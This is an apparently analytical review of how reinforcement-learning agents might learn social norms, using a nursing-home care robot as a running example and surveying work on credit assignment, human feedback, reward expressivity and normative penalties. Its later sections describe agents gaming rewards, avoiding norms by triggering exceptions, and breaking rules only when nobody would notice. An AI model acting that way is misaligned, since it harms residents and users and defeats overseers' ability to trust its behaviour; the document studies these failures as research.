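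In *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019) built the norms directly into the reward. Their simulated robot had to take a battery in a shop and pay at the till, in the right order. A program checked each norm, and the robot got a reward of 1 only when it had fulfilled them all. The robot learned to do this in a shop with three items, but with 13 items only one of ten training runs succeeded. Almost all runs succeeded once the researchers reduced the robot's 162 inputs to 39 by leaving out most details of objects the norms did not involve. The researchers also describe rewarding each norm separately, which gives earlier feedback but lets a robot break one norm and still collect the points for the others. They suggest cancelling all later rewards after a violation. In every version, somebody had to write the norms precisely enough for a program to check them.

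Curiosity bonuses reward an agent for reaching states it has seldom visited. They work well on the lock if the agent can tell where it is, because 20 positions with two buttons each make only 40 position-button pairs to try. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents a systematic exploration method for such problems and tests it on a lock that random presses would open with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But curiosity bonuses are only sensible where unfamiliar places are safe to visit. In a nursing home, the places a robot has seldom seen include bathrooms and the bedrooms of sleeping residents, and the bonus would reward the robot for entering them.

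Return redistribution tackles credit assignment. In the version known as RUDDER, a second model learns to predict an episode's total reward from the part that has happened so far. Each action then gets the change in the prediction as its credit:

credit for step t = prediction after step t − prediction before step t

If the prediction drops from 8 to −1 when the robot walks in, walking in gets −9, even if the complaint comes the next morning. The predictor needs many finished episodes to learn from, including some with complaints. It also learns correlations, which may not be causal.

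Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, proves that the data may not even show whether an action helped or harmed. The same problem can arise in the nursing home. Suppose the robot happens to knock on exactly the evenings when a resident has a visitor, it cannot detect visitors, and nobody ever complains. If walking in on a visitor without knocking would have caused a complaint, knocking is the better habit. If knocking on the other evenings would have woken the resident, it is the worse one. The robot's records would be identical in both cases.

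Step-level reward models score each step of an attempt as it happens. For mathematics, a computer can produce the training data by restarting from a given step many times and marking the step as good if enough of the continuations reach the right answer. This requires an answer to check and the ability to go back to an earlier step, but a real social interaction can't be rerun from the moment before a robot acted.

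### Language-model agents on long tasks

Language models are a hard test for these remedies. Zhang covers 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026. A model solving a mathematics problem writes one answer of perhaps 500 to 30,000 tokens. A model repairing software may take from 20 to more than 100 turns and produce several hundred thousand tokens, with a single score at the end.

A popular algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times and gives every token in an attempt the same credit, equal to the attempt's score minus the average score. If two attempts in eight succeed, every token in those two gets +0.75 and every token in the other six gets −0.25. If one bad decision at turn 3 makes an attempt fail, GRPO also penalizes the dozens of good decisions after it. Zhang reports that agents trained on such coarse feedback have sometimes settled into repeating the same safe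 actions, much like the robot that gives up lamps.

Assigning credit more finely improves results, usually by a moderate amount. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) uses final successes to train a model to judge individual steps, and reports gains of up to 4.1 percentage points across five benchmarks. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines credit for the whole attempt with credit for each step, and achieved the highest average success rates among the methods compared on simulated household tasks and online shopping. But step-level credit can still be wrong. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) examines a failed household task in which one step-level method gave its worst score to a step that had made real progress, because it compared the step with attempts that later succeeded.

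Much of the exploration problem disappears before RL begins, because a language model has already learned a great deal from text. If an agent had a 90% chance of pressing the right button at each of the lock's 20 steps, it would open the lock about once in eight episodes. If one of those steps followed an unfamiliar rule, and the agent picked the right action there only once in a thousand times, it would need about 7,400 episodes on average. Yuan and Xie cite a similar theoretical result, that under the usual training objective RL finds a good answer efficiently only if the original model already produces it reasonably often. A language model that has read about nursing homes would probably try knocking early, but it would be much slower to discover a local greeting that appears in no text.

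For many tasks, there is no reliable score. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, give the example of a web form that appears to go through but doesn't show whether the agent filled in each field correctly. Their agents start from expert demonstrations. At each point in a demonstration, the agent tries some alternatives to the expert's action and observes the results, such as an error message. It then learns either to predict these results or to explain why the expert's choice was better.

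Both methods beat plain imitation on all eight benchmarks. On a travel-planning test, one model's success rate rose from 17.2% to 32.2%. Where a score was available, RL worked better after this training than after imitation alone, and RL without any preparation did worst. So an agent can learn from its own actions without rewards, but it still needs demonstrations to learn which action was better, so this is not strictly trial and error. The care robot could learn to predict that an action will startle a resident, but it would still need a nurse's example to learn that knocking was right.

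### Whether these successes remove the problem

Delay alone does not prevent RL from working, and an agent can learn from very little information if it starts with useful knowledge and can practise millions of times. But even if agents can learn from one score after a hundred turns, this only partly supports the view that sparse and delayed feedback is a minor obstacle to learning norms.

But in most of this work the score is reliable, because a program can check whether the answer is correct or the repaired software passes its tests. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) observes that existing methods mainly improve how an external reward is divided among the steps of an attempt. If a resident is upset and says nothing, the evening scores the same 10 points as a polite one, or slightly more because the robot was quicker. Dividing those points differently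 cannot show that walking in was wrong. Checking individual steps is even harder. Zhang lists asking a user for clarification among the actions whose usefulness is subjective, and the usefulness of most social behaviour is subjective too.

A better reply is that another language model could act as judge. Several of the methods that Zhang reviews already have a model score each turn, and one improved success on a tool-use benchmark by more than 6%. If the judge had learned from its training data that people should knock, it could penalise the care robot immediately for failing to do so, in simulation, before the robot met any residents. This might work very well for widespread norms. But the judge would have learned those norms from what people have written, so the robot would be learning from other people's instructions and examples by way of a reward. The judge would also have no access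 to rules specific to one building. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* mentions another risk with step-level reward models, which is that an agent may learn to earn high scores from the model without doing the task any better.

### When other people bear the errors

Each of the 50 violations in the sanction example affects a resident, unlike a robot's falls in a simulator, which harm nobody. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) points out that exploring seldom improves on a strategy that is already good, so it is wasteful and potentially dangerous for an agent that has real responsibilities while it is still learning.

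The agent's reward understates this harm. Suppose −8 is a fair measure of how much an intrusion upsets a resident. Fifty intrusions then do 400 points of harm, but the robot receives only five penalties, totaling 40 points. An agent that weighs the benefits of exploring against its own penalties will therefore explore far too much.

The robot may also have no reason to stop walking in without knocking. A penalty of 8 that follows one violation in ten averages 0.8 per violation, while knocking lowers the robot's reward by 0.9 because it delays the glass of water. Even with perfect credit assignment, the robot would do slightly better by never knocking. The residents would have to complain more often or more severely to change its behavior, so the work of training would fall on the people it disturbs.

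Spreading the trials over many robots doesn't reduce the total number of violations. Ten robots that pooled their experience would need only five violations each, but the residents would still put up with 50. Practising on simulated residents would spare the real ones only if the simulator's builders already knew the norm.

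## Approval and disapproval as messages

Rudin and colleagues' walking robot got its score from a formula, but a care robot at a resident's door gets a penalty only if a person gives it one. The resident has to notice that the robot came in without knocking, see this as rude rather than as a sensor fault, and decide that complaining is worth the trouble. Such feedback is called socially mediated because it depends on another person's attention, judgement and choice. Much of it is evaluative feedback, a person's judgement of how good an action was, often given as praise, blame or a number.

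A learner can treat praise as a reward, good in itself, and try to collect as much of it as possible, or as a message from which to infer what the person giving it wants. Psychologists have often assumed that learners treat praise as a reward, and so explained social learning by the same mechanism that makes a rat press a lever for food. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue that evaluative feedback works best as a message.

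The two readings predict different behaviour once the praise stops. Suppose a nurse gives the care robot 2 points of praise for the first knock at each door. The praise raises the value of knocking and then going in from 8.1 to 10.1, compared with 9 for walking straight in, so the robot knocks. When the nurse goes on leave, a robot that maximises reward learns that knocking is worth only 8.1 again and goes back to walking straight in. A robot that took her praise as information about the right way to enter keeps knocking, because her absence is no evidence that knocking has become wrong. Ho and colleagues make the same point about a father who praises his daughter for sharing her toys and presumably hopes that she will still share when he is out of the room.

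### A loop that pays better than finishing

Praise can mislead a reward-maximising learner even while the teacher is present. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, describe an owner who wants Fido, a puppy, to walk along a path to the house and keep out of the garden. Their map has nine tiles:

| B | C | House |
|---|---|---|
| A | garden | garden |
| Start | garden | garden |

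Suppose the owner praises each correct step (+0.5), scolds each wrong one (−0.5) and gives a biscuit (+1) when Fido enters the house, which ends the lesson. She also praises him for stepping out of the garden onto the path, since leaving the garden is correct.

From A, Fido can go home through B and C. He can also walk to B and C, step down into the garden for a scolding, and step left onto A for more praise. That lap earns a net +1 and leaves him where he began. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two plans are worth:

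going home = 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.76

one lap = 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.81 × 0.5 + 0.729 × 0.5 = 0.9095

laps forever = 0.9095 / (1 − 0.9⁴) = 2.64

If Fido maximises praise, he will therefore circle through the flowerbeds and never go into the house. Computer scientists call such a loop a positive reward cycle. The robot that knocked forever because its designer rewarded every knock had the same problem. Fido's owner could break the loop by giving him a shock (−1) instead of a scolding for entering the garden, which lowers the value of circling to 1.47. She could also praise him only for going into the house, but both fixes require her to anticipate the loop.

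A learner that reads praise as a message doesn't add up future praise at all. It asks which behaviour the teacher is probably trying to teach, using Bayes' rule:

P(target | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | target) × P(target)

At tile C, Fido can go right into the house, back to B or down into the garden. Suppose he starts by thinking each is equally likely to be correct, and expects his owner to give the right response nine times in ten. He steps into the garden and she scolds him. The probability that the garden was correct falls from 33% to 5%, and the other two rise to 47% each. If she praises him the next time for entering the house, the probability that the house is correct rises to 89%. The calculation doesn't include the praise he could collect by circling.

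### How people teach virtual dogs

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested which kind of learner people have in mind when they teach. In their first experiment, already reported in the 2015 paper, 39 people recruited online watched 24 virtual dogs take one step each on the nine-tile map. The participants responded with a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to treats (+1).

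Thirty-six of the 39 participants gave feedback that contained at least one positive reward cycle, judged by their own view of what a dog would prefer. The average feedback for a six-step lap through the garden added up to +1.20. Thirty-five people said that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing, so the cycles did not come from a belief that dogs are indifferent to later praise. According to Ho and colleagues, only one participant's feedback followed the pattern that suits a reward maximiser.

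Fifteen participants taught in roughly the way Fido's owner does. Another 16 praised any step onto the path, including steps away from the house, so a dog could have earned praise indefinitely by pacing back and forth.

To test whether people treat praise as a message but biscuits and shocks as rewards, the researchers gave 40 people a purely physical scale (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and 40 others a purely verbal one. Positive reward cycles appeared in the feedback of 36 people in the physical group and 35 in the verbal group.

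In two further experiments, participants trained a single dog that the researchers had programmed to improve regardless of what they did. When the dog walked the six-step lap after two perfect days, it still earned an average of +0.67. After seven perfect days, the lap earned +0.19, which was not distinguishable from zero. By then, participants were praising correct steps less, but they had not stopped.

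Finally, three groups of 180 people trained programs that actually learned. Four of the six programs maximised reward, and the other two treated feedback as a message. All six learned to stay on the path. In the first group, people taught the whole task to the message-based programs but to none of the reward maximisers, which went in circles to collect praise. The message-based programs also did better in the second group, where the dogs never explored at random, and in the third, where the learner appeared as a four-year-old boy who had to keep his muddy feet off a carpet. People did not reduce their praise when a learner exploited it, and in the two dog versions they gave some of the exploiters slightly more.

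All six reward-maximising programs learned the task from a simulated teacher that rewarded only arrival at the house and punished trespassing and backtracking. They were poorly suited to the way ordinary people teach, and the algorithms that were best at maximising reward tended to be the worst at learning what people wanted.

These results come from teachers who watched every step, had one clear goal and knew that their job was to teach. A resident who snaps at a robot, however, may just want it to leave. Ho and colleagues did not test how people would train something they took to be a robot. They also grant that people may mix the two approaches, and that praise can probably signal "correct" only because it is pleasant. Still, people seem to think of punishment outside teaching in a similar way. Across four experiments, *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference*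 found that people expect harmless punishments that communicate something to work as well as harmful ones, and expect learning to depend on how easily the offender can infer the message. The experiments measured only these expectations, so offenders may learn differently.

### TAMER and COACH

Computer scientists had already begun to change the learning rule to suit human teachers. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, which learns to predict how the trainer will judge each action in each state. It then takes the action with the best predicted judgement, without considering feedback on later actions, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. They reasoned that a good trainer has already considered the long-term effects. On Fido's map, this rule leads straight home because the trainer praises the correct step at each tile.

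TAMER also allows for human reaction time. In one test, an agent driving a simulated car up a hill chose an action about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that a trainer's key press referred to something between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier. An action that began 0.3 seconds before the press and ended 0.15 seconds before it would get 25% of the credit, and the two actions before it would get 37.5% each. This works when an attentive trainer is at the keyboard, but a complaint made the next morning falls far outside the window.

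Nine people, some of whom could not program, trained TAMER to play Tetris. By the third game it cleared about 66 lines, while most of the automatic methods in the comparison had learned nothing by then. The best automatic method eventually cleared more than 580,000 lines per game, but only after 3,000 games. Human judgement gave TAMER a fast start but probably also limited how well it could play, since most trainers stopped after five games, thinking they could not improve it further.

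A learner that ignores the future can't work out from praise what the trainer ultimately wants. Knox and Stone later found, in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), that far-sighted learners could succeed if reaching the goal did not end the task. Suppose Fido went straight back to Start after each biscuit and the lesson continued. Going home would earn 2.5 points every four steps, while a lap through the garden would earn only 1. But far-sighted learners ran into trouble again when they mostly updated their estimates for states near their current one, as many practical algorithms do.

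Teachers also change their standards as the learner improves. MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed that whether people praise or criticise a decision depends on how the learner currently behaves. Their algorithm, COACH, therefore treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better an action was than the learner's usual behaviour:

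advantage = value of this action − average value of current behaviour

Suppose a resident rates walking in at 0, knocking and entering at once at 6, and knocking and waiting for an answer at 10. At first, the robot walks in nine times out of ten and knocks and enters the other time, so its average rating is 0.6. Knocking and entering is then 5.4 better than usual, and the resident praises it. Months later, the robot waits nine times out of ten and knocks and enters the other time, so its average is 9.6. Knocking and entering is now 3.6 worse than usual, and the resident criticizes it. Waiting is only 0.4 better than usual, so it gets only faint praise.

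A learner that treated these numbers as fixed grades might remember 5.4 for knocking and entering, see the grade for waiting sink towards 0.4, and return to the old habit. COACH uses each signal only to make the latest action more or less likely, so fading praise slows its learning without reversing it. MacGlashan and colleagues used it to train five behaviours on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. The declining praise in the dog experiments partly fits their account. But if people gave feedback purely on advantage, a dog that had been perfect for a week should have received no praise for a correct step, and it still received about 0.4.

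In 2009, Knox and Stone named language as an obstacle to teaching by advice, since many systems required people to write their advice as code. Language models have mostly removed that obstacle. A robot can now use a verbal correction such as "Not while I'm dressing", which combines a judgement with an instruction and carries far more information than a key press.

### Four ways to misread a reaction

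Most reactions to a breach of a norm are not explicit, so even a robot that knows exactly when it offended may not know which act the person meant. A resident who frowns as the robot enters her room may object that it didn't knock, that she is dressing, that it moved too fast or that it came in at all. Each objection calls for different behaviour at the next door. The person may also be objecting to something that hasn't happened yet. Ho and colleagues describe a mother who scolds her toddler for climbing onto a chair because from there he could reach a butcher's knife on the counter. He would misunderstand her if he learned only to avoid chairs.

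Silence is ambiguous too. TAMER learns nothing from it, because the trainer may have looked away or left satisfied. COACH treats silence as a sign that the action was about as good as usual. How much the care robot can conclude from silence depends on how often residents speak up. Suppose it is undecided whether it may go through an open door without knocking, and residents protest at one violation in ten. One entry without a protest raises the probability that this is allowed from 50% to only 53%. It would take 28 such entries to reach 95%, and each might be a violation. If residents protested at nine violations in ten, two entries without a protest would be enough to reach 99%.

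A person's disapproval may also be only her own. Suppose a night nurse scolds the robot for knocking because it wakes people. She may be stating the rule for the night shift, or she may be the only one on the staff who minds. Three scoldings from her are weaker evidence of a norm than one each from three nurses. The experiments with virtual dogs avoided this question because each dog had a single teacher. *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (Alkoby, Rath and Stone, 2019) proposes STAR, which would give people separate channels for marking an action as ineffective and as socially unacceptable. The nurse could then show that she finds the knock improper and not merely slow. But STAR assumes that the human teammates know the team's norms, so it would treat her disapproval as the community's.

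Finally, the signal may not be a sanction. If a car horn sounds while a delivery robot is crossing a road, the driver may be rebuking the robot, warning it about a cyclist, greeting a friend or complaining about another car. Treating a warning as a punishment could teach the robot to avoid an acceptable crossing. Pleasant signals can also mislead. Ho and colleagues give the example of people who can't help laughing when someone passes gas. A robot that treated laughter as a reward would learn to provoke it. People use cues such as eye contact or hearing their own name to tell when someone means to communicate with them, but a horn provides neither.

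### When nobody breaks the rule

All four cases include a reaction to interpret, but there may be none where everyone complies. For example, the staff of two nursing homes might all knock at every door. Residents of one home would be outraged if anyone stopped, while nobody in the other cares about the habit. A robot watching for sanctions would see none in either home, so however long it watched, it could not tell from their absence whether knocking was a norm or just a habit.

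Even if people occasionally break a rule, a robot may see very few sanctions. Suppose the staff enter rooms 200 times a day, one entry in a thousand breaks the rule, and one violation in ten draws a sanction. A robot watching every door would see one sanction every 50 days on average. A classifier trained to predict which behaviour draws disapproval would have almost no examples to learn from.

### What a model of the teacher must contain

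A defender of learning from feedback can reply that people cope with all this, and that a machine with a good enough model of the people around it could too. The dog experiments support this reply. The message-reading programs had only a crude model of their teachers, in which praise means correct and punishment means incorrect, yet untrained people taught them the whole task. This worked even though, if people taught as they had in the opening experiment, many would have praised steps in the wrong direction.

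At a resident's door, the model would also have to estimate what the resident saw, whether her reaction was meant for the robot, how readily she complains, and what she expected of the robot. Ho and colleagues cite earlier studies in which learners took praise as a bad sign, and criticism as a good one, when they believed the teacher knew their ability. Lavish praise for an easy task can show that the teacher expects very little. To learn a norm from the resident's reaction, the robot would also need to estimate how far others in the home share her view.

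The model must also include the right rule among its possibilities. One program that read feedback as messages began with 2,592 possible target behaviours, all equally likely. Another considered only 398, which its designers derived by assuming that each tile is good, bad or neutral. In the dog experiments, people trained the first program faster because the narrower set initially led the second to treat the path as a goal in itself. A care robot whose model contained only rules about safety and comfort could misread every reaction to a breach of etiquette. If nobody ever reacted, even a perfect model of how people react would not help, and the robot would have to rely on what it already believed or on other kinds of evidence.

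Learning what residents want doesn't by itself make a robot act on it. The message-reading programs were designed to take the action they estimated was most likely to be correct, and they had no other goal. The care robot also has to deliver a glass of water, and knocking slows it down. Alkoby and colleagues propose judging effectiveness and social acceptability separately. Their agent picks the most effective action, checks it against a learned social filter and, if the filter rejects it, moves on to the next most effective. With this design, the care robot would knock, however much time it could save by walking straight in. They described the design only in outline and reported no experiments with it.

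## Prices and prohibitions: whether a reward can represent a norm

If residents complained immediately whenever the care robot broke a norm, and the robot always knew which act they meant, it would get feedback on norms as reliably as a walking robot gets feedback on balance. But the reward might still be unable to express what a norm requires. Even if it could, the robot might weigh the penalty for breaking the norm against the reward for delivering the glass of water.

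### Norms that depend on earlier events

A standard RL reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Computer scientists call such a reward Markov. Many norms also depend on what happened earlier. Suppose the care robot takes a resident to a clinic where people sit down only after visiting the front desk. Its state is just its position: at the desk, at the chairs or on the floor in between. Reaching the chairs earns 10 and ends the episode. To encourage the robot to check in, a designer adds a bonus for each visit to the desk. With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot's options are worth:

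| Bonus | Straight to the chairs | Desk once, then chairs | Desk forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| 1.9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 11.1 | 15.8 |

No bonus makes a single visit the best plan. After the visit, the robot is back on the floor in the same state as before, so if going to the desk was the better choice the first time, it still is. The designer can solve this by adding to the state whether the robot has been to the desk, then dropping the bonus and deducting 5 for reaching the chairs without checking in. Going straight to the chairs is now worth 5 and going to the desk first is worth 8.1, while a second visit only delays the 10.

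*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that no Markov reward can express certain tasks, even if the designer knows the environment perfectly. One kind of task in the paper is a set of acceptable policies, which the reward must rank above all others. For example, suppose a nursing home has two corridors, and people may walk on the left or the right as long as they pick the same side in both. To rank left-left above left-right, the reward in the second corridor must be higher for the left, but to rank right-right above right-left, it must be higher for the right, so no reward can do both. A similar example from the paper is an agent on a grid that may choose any direction but must always move in that direction.

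The researchers also wrote an algorithm that either builds a suitable reward for a task or reports that none exists. They tried it on random sets of policies in tiny environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more. They proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. That could be a problem for a company training one robot for several nursing homes.

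These results apply to rewards defined on the environment's own states, and Abel and colleagues leave rewards that depend on history to later work. In the corridors, the robot would only need to remember which side it chose first. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that one of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples depends on a state the agent never reaches. A Markov reward can always favour any one particular policy by giving a reward of 1 for whatever that policy would do and 0 for anything else. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), several rewards used together can always characterise a set of policies, provided each policy always does the same thing in the same state.

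### Who decides what to remember

*Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) uses the memory problem to criticise inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward from observed behaviour. It describes a world with three states in which the right action in the middle state depends on which side the agent came from. A policy that always takes the same action there is wrong half the time, and no Markov reward can favour the correct alternation.

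They also object that an inferred reward doesn't explain why an action was right. A person might respond to someone in pain by calling a nurse or by holding their hand. These actions look different but may follow the same norm. A robot that had only learned which actions to favour could not explain its choice or easily accept a correction to its reasons.

*Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) illustrates the memory problem with a simulated care robot. The robot must provide care if the person's most recent signal gave consent, and stop if it withdrew consent. The person gives each signal at about one step in ten, and the robot's state doesn't record earlier signals. A standard IRL algorithm learned from 30 correct demonstrations of 30 steps each. In each of 500 trials, the policy it learned did the wrong thing at between 30% and 70% of steps.

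Kasenberg and colleagues agree that adding the person's current preference to the state would work here, but point out that designers cannot know in advance what an unfamiliar norm will require a robot to remember. Knowing that is almost the same as knowing the norm. A robot that stored everything would never encounter the same state twice. The same problem held back Yuan and Xie's agent that saw only its past button presses.

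This objection has become weaker since 2018. An agent based on a language model usually has a record of earlier events, and what it learned from text helps it pick out the ones that matter. Kasenberg and colleagues themselves suggest that neural networks with memory might learn what to store, although people would find the result hard to inspect. But whoever supplies the reward must also remember what happened. A receptionist who came on duty after the robot passed the desk would not know to scold it when it reaches the chairs.

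### Penalties for breaking a formula

Designers can also write a norm in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time with operators such as "next", "until" and "eventually", and have a program keep track of it. The clinic's norm can be written as a description of its violation, in which the robot reaches the chairs before it has visited the desk. A computer can turn this description into a finite automaton, a simple machine that switches between a few states as events occur. Here it only needs to track whether the robot has been to the desk and whether it has just broken the norm. The robot receives the automaton's state along with its own, so it has exactly the memory that the norm requires.

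In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan call their version of this method a normative restraining bolt, after a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. The original restraining bolt rewarded an agent for satisfying a formula. This is a problem for conditional norms because an agent would be rewarded for satisfying "if you come to a tree, don't cut wood" even when there are no trees nearby.

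Their example of the problem is a merchant who earns 50 points for collecting a piece of wood or ore and another 100 for unloading it at the market. A norm forbids taking wood. No reward for each step on which the merchant complies would work, because it would have to be above 103 points to make the merchant leave the wood alone and below 60 to keep it from staying among bandits to collect points for not cutting down trees. Penalising violations avoids this because the merchant earns nothing by waiting.

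An exception can cancel a penalty. In one test, the merchant lost 100 points for taking wood but got them back if it had no wood yet, and it learned to take wood exactly once. In another, the merchant lost 50 points if it missed a sunset deadline at the market, and it learned to take a shorter, less profitable route.

### Duties that follow a violation

Some norms, which philosophers call contrary-to-duty obligations, apply only after someone has broken another norm. If the care robot enters without knocking and finds a resident dressing, it should apologise and leave. These obligations cause problems for an agent that treats its norms as a single condition to satisfy. Once the robot has entered without knocking, the condition "always knock, and apologise if you didn't" is false whether or not the robot apologises.

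Separate penalties give the robot a reason to apologise. Neufeld and colleagues deducted 5 points when their merchant entered a dangerous area and another 120 if it was attacked there and did not hand over its goods. The merchant had to pass through the first dangerous area, where bandits attacked and it surrendered its goods. It then avoided the second area, although going through there would have given it more to sell. This works only if the automaton resets after each violation. Otherwise, after the first violation, entering the second area would not have added to the merchant's penalty.

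In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (2026), Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler applied the method to neural networks playing Pac-Man. Without norms, agents trained with one of the paper's two learning algorithms ate an average of 3.6 ghosts per game. When a norm forbade eating ghosts, the average fell to 0.005. The agents still won 89% of their games, but their average score fell from about 1,500 to 840 because eating a ghost earns 200 points.

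The hardest set of norms contained a conflict. The agent had to eat a ghost before its score reached 100, but a weaker norm forbade eating ghosts at all, and the agent had to pause for a turn to make up for eating one. Agents using the same algorithm learned to break the weaker norm about as rarely as the stronger one allowed, eating about 1.1 ghosts per game. They missed the deadline in 3% of games and skipped the pause about three times per thousand games.

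These results show that a reward can represent norms involving order, exceptions and amends if the agent has the right memory. But the researchers wrote the norms, and a program signalled to the automaton each time the agent ate a ghost. They acknowledge that if a robot had to recognise such events itself, mistakes would cause undeserved or missing penalties. A nursing-home robot would need software to recognise a knock, an answer and perhaps an apology. Even in Pac-Man, training on the combinations of conflicting norms failed when the agents learned from screen images. The researchers attribute this to the delay before the penalty for not eating a ghost.

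### The argument that rewards turn norms into prices

Pac-Man's agents ate fewer ghosts when the penalty was higher, much as customers buy less of something when its price goes up. According to Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, this is all that a reward can achieve. They are writing about AI agents whose developers train them with rewards and penalties for how they behave. In outline, they argue:

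1. Such training changes an agent only by making rewarded behaviour more likely, and it rewards only behaviour that someone or something scores.
2. A reward can teach a norm only as a cost of breaking it, which the agent weighs against what it would gain.
3. Training imposes the cost only when the scoring catches a violation.
4. Training also rewards success at tasks, and sometimes only an unnoticed violation leads to success.
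5. In use, agents mostly act without anyone scoring them, can often tell or influence whether a violation would be noticed, and may face gains larger than any penalty they learned.
6. Some norms should never give way to such gains.
7. Relying on an agent to keep those norms requires evidence of what it does when violations would go unnoticed, and nobody currently has such evidence.

Therefore, where those norms apply, developers should remove the forbidden actions from the agent's options.

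Their main example is an email agent negotiating a deal, which must keep its client's messages confidential. An agent that treats confidentiality as a norm doesn't count closing the deal as a reason to reveal a message, whereas an agent that treats it as a price does, and will reveal the message if the deal is valuable enough. Norms can still give way to other norms, so the agent may be right to pass on a message that contains a threat to someone's life.

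### When a gain outweighs the penalty

Suppose an agent loses 10 points if someone notices it breaking a norm, and someone notices one time in five. The average penalty is 10 × 0.2 = 2 points. If each violation gains the agent 3 points, it nets 1 point on average, so an agent that maximises its reward will break the norm. Raising the penalty to 20 points makes the average penalty 4, which deters violations that gain the agent 3 points but not those that gain it 5. Even if someone noticed every time, the original penalty would not deter an agent that could gain 11.

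Arnold and colleagues gave a similar example in 2017. An agent in a shop can pay 30 dollars for a trinket worth 60 to it, or steal it and risk a penalty of 100. Buying leaves the agent 30 ahead, but stealing is worth more if the agent's chance of getting caught is below 30%.

If all the rewards in a world are known, a designer could set the penalty higher than any possible gain. For the ban on eating ghosts, Neufeld and colleagues searched penalties between 50 and 5,000 points and settled on 1,637, about eight times what a ghost was worth. In an earlier paper, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan calculated the penalties needed to enforce a strict order of priority among norms. They proved that if the norms never conflict, a policy that is best for every norm minimises the number of violations of each, with later violations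 counting for less. Even in small environments, the calculation took up to 256 gigabytes of memory for two norms.

Baum and colleagues answer that deployed agents may face gains that never came up in training. This is a serious worry for an agent that handles contracts or money, but less so for a robot at a bedroom door, which can usually gain only a few seconds by not knocking. For that robot, a moderate penalty would probably be enough if residents imposed it reliably.

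Another objection is that developers can impose a limit instead of a price. In constrained RL, an agent maximises its task reward while keeping some measure of harm below a threshold. Safe RLHF, for example, treats harmlessness in language models as a constraint. But as Baum and colleagues point out, it enforces the constraint with a multiplier that rises until harm is low enough on average. During training, the multiplier acts as a price that adjusts automatically. A limit on average harm also permits an occasional serious violation if the agent behaves well enough the rest of the time.

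A stronger reply is to rank compliance strictly above the task. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) keeps penalties for violations separate from the task reward. If the agent always compares compliance first and considers the task only to break ties, no task reward can outweigh a violation, however small the penalty. Baum and colleagues accept this, so a reward need not turn a norm into a price if the agent keeps several rewards and ranks them. But they object that a strict order fixes the same priorities in every context, and that it still counts only violations that someone notices.

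Strict priority can also make an agent useless. Neufeld and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that puts avoiding collisions above everything else. Because every trip carries some risk of a collision, the car never leaves the garage. They therefore allow slightly more violations of an important norm if this greatly improves compliance with a less important one. This is more practical, but it again lets the agent trade compliance away.

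Even an agent that ranks norms first may find a way around them. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, describes norm avoidance, in which an agent games its norms much as other agents exploit badly written rewards. If the rule about knocking doesn't apply while an alarm is sounding, a robot rewarded for entering quickly might learn to set off the alarm.

### When nobody notices

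In the example with a price of 2, the agent couldn't tell which violations someone would notice. Now suppose it can. It has five chances to gain 3 points by breaking the norm, and someone would notice exactly one violation.

| Policy | Penalty of 10 | Penalty of 20 | Penalty of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never breaks the norm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always breaks it | 5 | −5 | −985 |
| Breaks it only when nobody would notice | 12 | 12 | 12 |

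Higher penalties discourage an agent from always breaking a norm, but they don't affect one that breaks it only when nobody would notice. An agent can learn to do this without intending to deceive anyone. For example, a care robot penalized only when residents complain would learn to knock for those who complain and to walk in on residents who can't.

*Norms at a Price* (Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, 2026) made part of this argument two months earlier. It describes two hypothetical agents that behave identically whenever training scores them, but one of them breaks norms the rest of the time. Training treats them the same, and collecting more data doesn't help, because the agents would also behave identically in any newly scored situation. Which agent results therefore depends on the learning system's inductive bias, meaning its built-in tendencies. The paper takes no position on which agent this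 bias favours.

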